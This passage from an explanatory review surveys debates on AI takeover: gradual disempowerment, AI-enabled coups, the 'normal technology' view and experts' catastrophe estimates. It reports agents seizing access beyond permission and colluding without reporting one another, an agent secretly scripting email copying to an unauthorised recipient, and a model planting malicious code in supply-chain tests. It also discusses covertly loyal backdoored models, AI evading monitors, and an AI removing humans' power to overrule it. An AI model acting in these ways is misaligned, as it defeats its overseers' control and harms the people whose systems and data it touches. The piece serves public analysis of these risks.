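People could also keep control through property and votes. The participant who pressed this point hardest thought that AI-run companies would pay their profits to shareholders, as companies do now, who could spend the money as they liked. He asked why politicians would not win elections by opposing a system in which people starve while machines build gold statues to "AI gods". He wanted a simple story, plausible at each step, in which AI systems end up in power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

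A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that legal control can mean little in practice. He owned shares in companies but had little idea what they were doing, and he suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what happened in their firms. He expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first. AI systems with a legal right to own property could keep what they earned, which would greatly weaken the shareholders' position.

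In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud, another co-author, compared today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others. This is a good example of relative disempowerment but not of absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats stayed rich. Duvenaud also mentioned kings who became figureheads. But many kings gave up power only after a war or revolution, or for fear of one, so their decline looks more like a series of takeovers than gradual disempowerment.

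Nobody has yet told the story the critic asked for in enough detail to settle the matter. Davidson guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch, whose stories of mass death include one in which solar panels replace farms, is far more worried. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of other risks. These guesses rest on little evidence, and they differ partly because Davidson and Critch count different things. If the process ends with a few rich owners in charge, Davidson can count it as concentration of power.

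### Does competition punish caution?

Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries and companies that limit AI will fall behind. Christiano wrote in 2019 that some states might "really put on the brakes" but would soon become poorer and weaker than their rivals.

Whether this happens depends on whether caution reduces a country's output once or slows its growth. A country that gives up 10 per cent of its output to keep people in important jobs, but then grows as fast as its rival, stays at 90 per cent of the rival's size for ever. It can probably accept that. If caution instead slows its growth to 3 per cent a year while the rival grows at 10 per cent, the rival will be 3.7 times as large after 20 years. Caution is therefore most dangerous to a country if it slows innovation, for example by requiring people to approve every step of AI research. Rules that apply to everyone would remove the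 disadvantage, but rivals would have to agree to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the "accumulative" path described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. People who lose their jobs may vote for restrictions, and a financial crisis could cut off investment. The process could still resume afterwards, so the objection is stronger against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable than against the claim that it is possible.

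*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the same outcome could occur without competition. A single AI system whose goal is human welfare could rationally take away people's ability to overrule it, because losing that ability barely reduces their welfare as the system measures it. An international agreement to stop a race would not prevent this. Designers would have to make the system value people's ability to overrule it as well as their comfort.

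### Dependence and "handover"

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also asks whether people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. With takeovers and coups, by contrast, it may be too late once the danger is obvious. A slow process leaves more time, but people have to notice it. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

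They also have to be able to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and cannot realistically restore it. By this standard, a country could let AI run its hospitals and still be in control if it could take them back, which would require people who still knew how to run a hospital as well as the legal right to do so.

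Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, fears this kind of dependence. He told NDTV in November 2026 that people were already handing over more of civilisation's operations to machines. In his example, an office worker teaches an AI to do his job, the same happens at every level, and eventually the company runs without people. As people do less mental work, he said, their abilities weaken and they rely on AI even more. He called the end of this cycle "cognitive enfeeblement". He also described a faster scenario, in which AI systems decide humans are a threat and kill them.

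Russell described a mechanism but did not measure how quickly skills are fading. Some lost skills also matter little. People do less mental arithmetic than they used to, for example, but they still control calculators. The most important skills are those needed to check AI's work and to replace it if it fails. Governments could preserve some of these by, for instance, making officials run essential services without AI for a few days each year.

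That same month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself or of a superintelligence. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, according to Common Dreams. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to achieve this. Wang was writing about the next year, so he mostly had a fast change in mind, but "handover" also fits the slower process because people would be giving their power away.

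Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. The criticism is fair. It also illustrates the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, under which someone who runs a leading AI laboratory can see the problem clearly and still have strong reasons to continue.

Other critics thought Wang was worried about the wrong thing. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that the risk was "technofascists", not software, and that there was no risk of superintelligence. Common Dreams points out that AI systems already capable of surveillance and manipulation can give governments and companies more power over ordinary people. A few people could therefore gain control through AI whether or not Prescod-Weinstein is right about superintelligence.

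### AI-enabled coups

Many objections to gradual disempowerment assume that some humans, such as shareholders or politicians, will stay in control. *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how small that group could be. It argues that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country, even an established democracy, and describes three ways AI would make this easier.

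Today a coup fails if enough soldiers, officials and workers refuse to cooperate. AI systems could take over their jobs and obey only the person at the top. Anyone who controlled the machines could easily seize the invented state with its 2,000 police technicians. They would not need to replace the whole army first, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

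**Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to training, such as a company's chief executive, could make a model secretly loyal to him while it behaved normally in tests. If the company used this model to build the next one, the model could pass on its loyalty. Governments and armies might then install the new system without knowing whom it served. Researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights, so such a loyalty could be hard to find. But if developers can't reliably give a model the goals they intend, the plotter can't be sure that it will stay loyal after helping him into power.

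The leaders of an AI project could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons. Insiders already use models with abilities that nobody outside has, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that wrote 722 mathematical manuscripts. An intelligence explosion would make this more dangerous. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace.

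A plotter might combine all three. For example, a president could order the army to use a single company's systems, and the company's chief executive, who supports him, could give them a hidden loyalty. None of the three requires the AI to be misaligned in the usual sense, since it would be doing what someone in charge of it wanted.

### Safeguards against coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's own leaders ask. They also want auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and strong security to stop anyone from secretly changing them. Under their proposals, companies would publish the rules their models follow, monitor how staff use the models, and share powerful abilities with several independent parties. Governments would require military AI to obey the law, not just a commander, and buy it from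 more than one company.

Many of these measures need the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain. For example, a chief executive who wanted to seize power would want to choose the company's auditors. The measures are therefore easier to introduce early, while nobody knows who will have the most powerful systems and every company and party has reason to fear that someone else will.

The refusal rule is also in tension with corrigibility, because a model could misclassify its developer's legitimate orders as illegitimate and refuse them. Such mistakes would be less dangerous if the model refused to take part in a coup but did not resist shutdown or retraining. But then a plotter who controlled the training could remove the refusal. The rule therefore works only if several people with different interests have to approve any change to the model.

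### One project or many

Measures that reduce the risk of an AI takeover can make it easier for a few people to seize power. For example, a government could merge the leading AI companies into one secure project. Without rivals, the project could spend more time on testing, and fewer people could steal its models. But whoever ran it would have exclusive access to the best AI in the country. With many developers, nobody would have that advantage, but they would have to race each other, and any one of them could make a fatal mistake.

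The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* still leaves at most a hundred people in power. Someone who thinks AI takeover is much more likely than a coup, or much worse, may accept that outcome, but should be less willing to if they consider a permanent dictatorship almost as bad as extinction.

A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a person who tried to seize power with AI would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would have to trust AI systems with weapons and institutions, and could not easily have people check them while acting against those same people. Preventing coups would therefore also prevent some AI takeovers.

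Preventing a single project's leaders from using or retraining its most powerful models alone could reduce the risk of a coup. They might need approval from the legislature, a court and an independent technical body, each with its own experts and access to the systems. This would slow the project down, and it would protect people only while the experts understood the requests well enough to refuse them. If the experts came to rely on the project's own AI for that understanding, they would keep the right to decide but have no real influence, like the citizens Kulveit and colleagues describe.

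## The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They reject the assumption, made in most of the warnings so far, that AI systems would gain power soon after they gained ability.

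A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be important. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI might matter as much as electricity did, and that he was glad people were studying whether it threatens humanity. He and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, because they think nobody can estimate such risks reliably. A median forecast leaves room for much worse outcomes, so someone could expect people to stay in control and still put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent.

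### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, application and adoption. Researchers invent methods such as large language models, companies turn them into products, and people then have to change how they work to benefit from those products. Progress can be fast at one stage and slow at the next.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example. Factory owners at first used it to replace the steam engine and gained little. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and trained workers differently, which took about 40 years.

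Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had made.

User numbers can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which means people were 25 per cent more productive in the hours when they used AI.

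Business data from 2026 mostly fit the view that AI is a normal technology. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of large firms scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, so customers are buying a lot of AI before it improves their own results.

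### Research inside AI companies

An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it is ready, without waiting for the public to adopt it, and these researchers are experts who can quickly rearrange their work around it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that adoption there took months. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of AI progress.

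In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor responded that they do not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, because many obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems. For example, improving a system's design does not give it access to a hospital's patient records or secure a regulator's approval. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

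Narayanan made this condition more prominent in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, he and Kapoor had said their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself. In the talk, he maintained that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and said he wasn't losing sleep over self-improvement.

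Some evidence supports his calm. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the title of an August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two projects are a small sample, though, and AI can speed up research a good deal before it can do the research alone.

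The argument from slow adoption also fits jobs much better than loss of control. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted it for the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), agreeing that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

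The same is true of an AI system that attacks without instructions. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, because OpenAI never meant to release it. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it rather than when they develop it. They could reply that running thousands of agents on connected computers is a kind of deployment, but then the years of cautious adoption they describe would not come before the danger.

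### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop a very capable AI system from becoming powerful. People who expect superintelligence, they say, doubt that anyone can do this, so they try to give the system the right goals instead.

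They also think that more intelligence would help less than people expect. AI far surpasses people at chess, where fast calculation is decisive. But much of the error in forecasting political events may be due to chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, and one who says 70 per cent will average 0.21. But a system that found evidence raising the chance to 95 per cent could expect a score of about 0.05. The argument therefore depends on how much of today's error is due to chance and how much to missing information, which is hard to determine in advance.

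Alexander objected that there is no reason to think evolution made people as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were comparing AI with trained people who use tools, including AI tools, rather than with unaided brains. Better AI can therefore improve both sides of the comparison.

This makes it easier for people to keep up, but only if their AI tools do what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in chess, a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. If other tasks became like chess, people would have only as much power as their AI systems allowed, and alignment would matter after all.

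Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is persuasion. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This seriously challenges the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier experiment. A better test would be persuading an employee to hand over a password when he could be fired for it.

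The gains in mathematics fit the normal-technology view more easily. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise as chess programs do, and mathematics has few of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals. In computer security, an agent can also tell at once whether it has broken in, but breaking in gives it access to real systems, which is a form of power.

This ability is growing quickly in OpenAI's newest models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether they would plant malicious code in software that others install, without being asked to and when the targets were off limits. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute tested Astra before its release and with OpenAI's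 security filters switched off, so the figure is weak evidence of how the public version would behave.

### Control by ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI with methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly. Circuit breakers can stop it automatically. Since the "flash crash" of 2010, stock exchanges have used them to halt trading. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision an AI system makes, because that would cancel most of the benefit of using AI, and the person would soon approve everything without looking.

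Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out instead. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs unsupervised, but think the resulting accidents will discourage them.

They also say that companies often neglect safety until the law penalises them for neglecting it, as happened with steamboats and meatpacking. They think safety has helped self-driving car companies succeed. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out differently, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a particular product. The Hugging Face attack was easier to trace, but it happened in a test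 of an unreleased model, which product laws may not cover.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth until they measured its path more precisely. They doubt the risk mainly because companies test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. For example, a company would never let a robot run a factory if it had robbed a shop when sent to get paperclips.

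The July agents do not fit this reasoning well, because they took access that nobody had trusted them with. But OpenAI had neglected methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including least privilege and monitoring. The incident is good evidence that companies don't always use ordinary controls, but weak evidence that these controls fail when used.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two camps in AI safety, one concerned with alignment and the other with outside controls. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They mention a lesser-known attack where OpenAI agents tried to upload malware to a public software repository.

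Security might still fail against a more capable attacker. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell asks how people could keep power for ever over systems far more powerful than themselves. Even if a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attacks, when 700 agents each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is about 50 per cent. A good monitor would detect the early failures and shut the agents out, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want several kinds of defence. But an AI system clever enough to understand the monitor might avoid those early failures.

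Safeguards can also have side effects. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told Hindustan Times that protection has to cover both the AI and the system around it.

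### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm from AI, an approach they call resilience, instead of limiting who can build it. Some measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better security for power grids, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, such as releasing models openly and encouraging competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

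"AI as Normal Technology" gives two main reasons for opposing "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. The policy is hard to enforce, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. It also leaves society dependent on secrecy, with no other defence if someone steals a dangerous model from the only company that holds it.

In May 2026 they supported this with examples from computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but encryption later made online banking possible.

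They also conceded that AI might give attackers an advantage over defenders for a while, putting schools, hospitals and small government offices at real risk. They accepted that restricting access to the best models could help in the short run, but they think this gains only a few months before similar models become widely available. That would be enough time for a large company to repair its systems, but probably not for a small hospital with no security staff.

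Resilience is difficult in practice because it requires many institutions to act, and it offers little protection if governments don't prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work and that its record so far is underwhelming. Their best reply is that nonproliferation would also depend on competent governments, and would need many of them to cooperate.

Resilience also helps less against a misaligned AI than against human criminals, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a well-defended power grid is harder for either to attack. Defenders will increasingly use AI themselves, so a fault in a widely used model could affect attack and defence at once. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this is a reason to want many different models.

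### LeCun and Marcus

Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI progress will stall. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, the two wrote that this should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view. The computer scientist Yann LeCun does expect today's approach to stall. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI has to learn how the physical world works, for instance from video, and he left Meta to found a company that works on this.

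One of his arguments, which he has made in talks since 2023, is that language models build their answers piece by piece, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that the model can't undo, the model completes 100 steps without an error 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but models can often find and correct their mistakes, and some now write long proofs that pass a computer check. The argument has held up badly for tasks whose results can be reliably checked, and better for other tasks.

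Even if LeCun is right about language models, people could still lose control of another kind of AI. He is trying to build an alternative, so his objection is mainly about which method will succeed and how long it will take.

Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models. He expects them to cause grave harm, but not extinction any time soon. He considers them unreliable, which is only partly reassuring, because the July agents made many mistakes and still broke in.

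Marcus also objects to how people describe such incidents. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), he criticises Patel, a podcaster, for writing of "secret AI civilizations" in his summary of the Hugging Face attack. Marcus cites the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done bad things and that OpenAI needed much better containment, but called Patel's language dangerously misleading. A civilisation would have lasting aims of its own, and there is little evidence that these agents had any.

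### Markets and rival AIs

Some sceptics accept nearly every forecast about AI's abilities but still do not expect a takeover. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker (not to be confused with Arvind Narayanan), expects recursive self-improvement within a year. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he put the risk of doom by 2050 at zero, or 5 per cent at the high end. He argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which many companies and AI systems compete, and that every data centre takes money and time to build. He compares a single AI that quickly outgrows all the others to a perpetual motion machine.

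The need for money and computers limits any AI system that tries to operate alone, and it helped end the July attack. This limit matters less if the system makes a profit, because its owners will pay for more computers. Markets also do little to stop a company from harming people who aren't its customers, as happened in the steamboat and meatpacking industries before regulation.

Rivalry would protect people best if several AI systems were about equally strong and had different goals. One that tried to seize power would then face all the others. A rapid intelligence explosion could destroy this balance by putting one company far ahead. The systems might also cooperate against people. Hundreds of agents did so in July without reporting anyone. But they all came from one company and most ran on the same model, so this is much weaker evidence that competitors' systems would collude.

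Even if AI systems don't collude, people might not benefit from competition between them. European empires competed fiercely for centuries, and this seldom helped the people they colonised. AI systems could similarly limit one another's power while none of them protected human interests.

Trade offers people some further protection. According to comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 reports or 100 designs in an hour, and a person can produce one report or five designs. Each design takes the person the time needed for a fifth of a report, while it takes the AI the time needed for a whole report. If they trade designs for half a report each, the person can make five designs in an hour and exchange them for 2.5 reports, instead of writing one.

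But if the AI costs a dollar an hour and its owners can run as many copies as they like, it can make a design for one cent. Nobody will pay a person more than that for a design, so the person earns at most five cents an hour. The principle also assumes that both sides respect property, and a system strong enough to take resources has less reason to trade for them.

### What would favour each side

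Slow adoption by ordinary businesses will not settle the dispute, because it is also consistent with *AI 2027*, where the decisive events happen inside one company. A few other observations would be more informative.

| Area | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour those who expect a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI's contribution levels off because people still have to choose the experiments | Each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, with less and less human direction |
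| Cyberattacks | Hospitals and power grids repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them | Damage keeps growing even where defenders have equally good AI |
| Persuasion | Trained people with simple tools do as well as AI when the listener has a lot to lose | AI systems regularly talk employees into giving them access |
| Rival AIs | Agents from different companies report one another's misconduct | They help one another evade their overseers |

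Narayanan and Kapoor would have the most trouble explaining another attack like July's at a company that had limited its agents' access, kept its monitors on and responded to the first alert.

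## A researcher's Thanksgiving letter and the probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability of catastrophe, but Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, gave two in November 2026. On Thanksgiving, the 26th, he posted an open letter to his family on X, titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the first Thanksgiving when Jurkovic was not sure his family would live to see the next one.

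Jurkovic thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow frontier AI. He also gives a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because an AI system has taken over or AI has badly disrupted everyday life. These are his personal estimates, not METR's, and he has said he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

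### What the letter warns of

Jurkovic describes three routes to disaster. An AI system could escape control and get into critical infrastructure, someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, or political and business leaders could carelessly hand their power to AI systems. Only the first resembles the takeover Christiano describes. The second requires a capable model and a person who wants to kill, but the model doesn't have to be misaligned. The third looks like a fast version of the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The same forecaster should therefore give a higher probability for any of the three happening than for AI takeover alone.

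Webdunia's *2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI*, a Hindi summary of the letter, gives more of his reasoning. Jurkovic points to the companies that AI systems hacked in 2026. The harm so far has been mostly financial, but he thinks 2027 could bring many deaths and an event far more disruptive than COVID. He is extrapolating, since the July agents took data and login details and did not try to hurt anyone. But an agent could cause deaths without intending to, for example by disabling a hospital's computers while looking for something else.

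The 2030 figure depends more on superintelligence. Without strict global rules, Jurkovic expects AI to begin improving itself and says it could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers. Such systems might adopt goals incompatible with human survival.

Much of the letter is about ordinary life. Jurkovic expects most present jobs to disappear within ten years even if humanity survives, and says friends who recently became parents worry about whether their children will live to school age. He advises his family to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, along with some cash in case online banking fails. These supplies would help after a cyberattack on the power grid but not after a takeover, so his advice applies to the milder of the two outcomes in his 2027 estimate.

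Press coverage simplified the numbers. The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) leaves out the condition that nobody slows development down. Faisal's headline keeps the condition but makes the forecast about survival, although people could be disempowered and still survive.

### How the yearly risks compare

When Jurkovic published the letter, about 4.1 years remained until the end of 2030. If the risk is the same every year and the chance of getting through the whole period is one half, the yearly risk *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)^4.1 = 0.5, so *h* is about 15.6 per cent. The total risk over the 1.1 years to the end of 2027 is then about 17 per cent.

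That is within Jurkovic's range of 5 to 20 per cent, but the range also covers severe disruption from which people could recover, so the chance of destruction or disempowerment alone is probably smaller. If that chance were 5 per cent, the risk would have to average about 19 per cent a year over the following three years to reach even odds by the end of 2030. Jurkovic therefore seems to expect the danger to grow, as it would if AI kept becoming more capable.

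Christiano's estimates from September 2026 rise in a similar way. He gave a 4 per cent chance of an AI takeover within one year and 15 per cent within three. A constant risk of 4 per cent a year would give only 11.5 per cent over three years, so his estimates imply an average risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years.

A constant 15.6 per cent a year would give about 40 per cent over three years, far above Christiano's 15 per cent. But the two men disagree less than these figures suggest, because Christiano counted only takeovers and his overall estimate already allows for the chance that companies or governments slow AI down. For example, someone might give a slowdown a 40 per cent chance and think it would reduce the risk from 50 to 20 per cent. Their overall estimate would be 38 per cent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20), even though they agree with Jurkovic about the risk without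 a slowdown. Christiano also raised his one-year estimate in November. The coin-flip figure in his lectures assumes fast development, as Jurkovic's estimate does, but has no date.

### Estimates from other researchers

Several people at AI companies also give high figures. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really,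 really badly". That could mean extinction, a dictatorship or something milder, so it is unclear how far he and Hubinger disagree.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving is more pessimistic about extinction than Jurkovic, whose estimate, also about 50 per cent, includes futures in which people survive without power.

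Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is even more pessimistic. Зеркало.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%*, a Russian-language report of an article in The Times, quotes him as saying the chance of extinction is at least 95 per cent on the current path. The report says Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies agree with him, but its evidence is the one-sentence statement they signed in 2023. That statement gives no probability, and Hinton's own figures are far lower.

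Those figures vary with the source. Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* gives Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years, while Faisal gives it as 10 per cent within ten years. At a constant rate, 10 per cent per decade would be 27 per cent over thirty years, which is above Miron's range. Hinton may have become more worried, he may think the first decade is the most dangerous, or one of the reports may be wrong.

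### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys avoid relying on a few famous people, but the answers depend on the wording. In the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The second wording probably led researchers to think about a specific way for things to go wrong.

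Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Serious concern is therefore common among AI researchers, but a 50 per cent chance by 2030 would be an unusually high estimate.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated the risks for months. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, so their record is weaker evidence about the rest of the century. They also predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did,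 while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. However, underestimating AI's ability in mathematics doesn't mean they were wrong about extinction.

The Institute then brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Their medians for a broader class of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI could change the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about the same thing.

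| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Extinction | None given | Current path continues | At least 95% |
| Jurkovic | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | By the end of 2030 | No substantial slowdown | About 50% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | None stated | About 50% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None stated | 25% |
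| Jurkovic | AI takeover or severe disruption of everyday life | By the end of 2027 | None stated | 5–20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | None | 15% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Thirty years | None stated | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given | None | Median 5% |
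| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |

An average of this column would mean nothing, because the rows count different events over different periods.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of these people give a number without showing how they reached it. Joe Carlsmith showed each step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), so readers can see which one they disagree with. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities.

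| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
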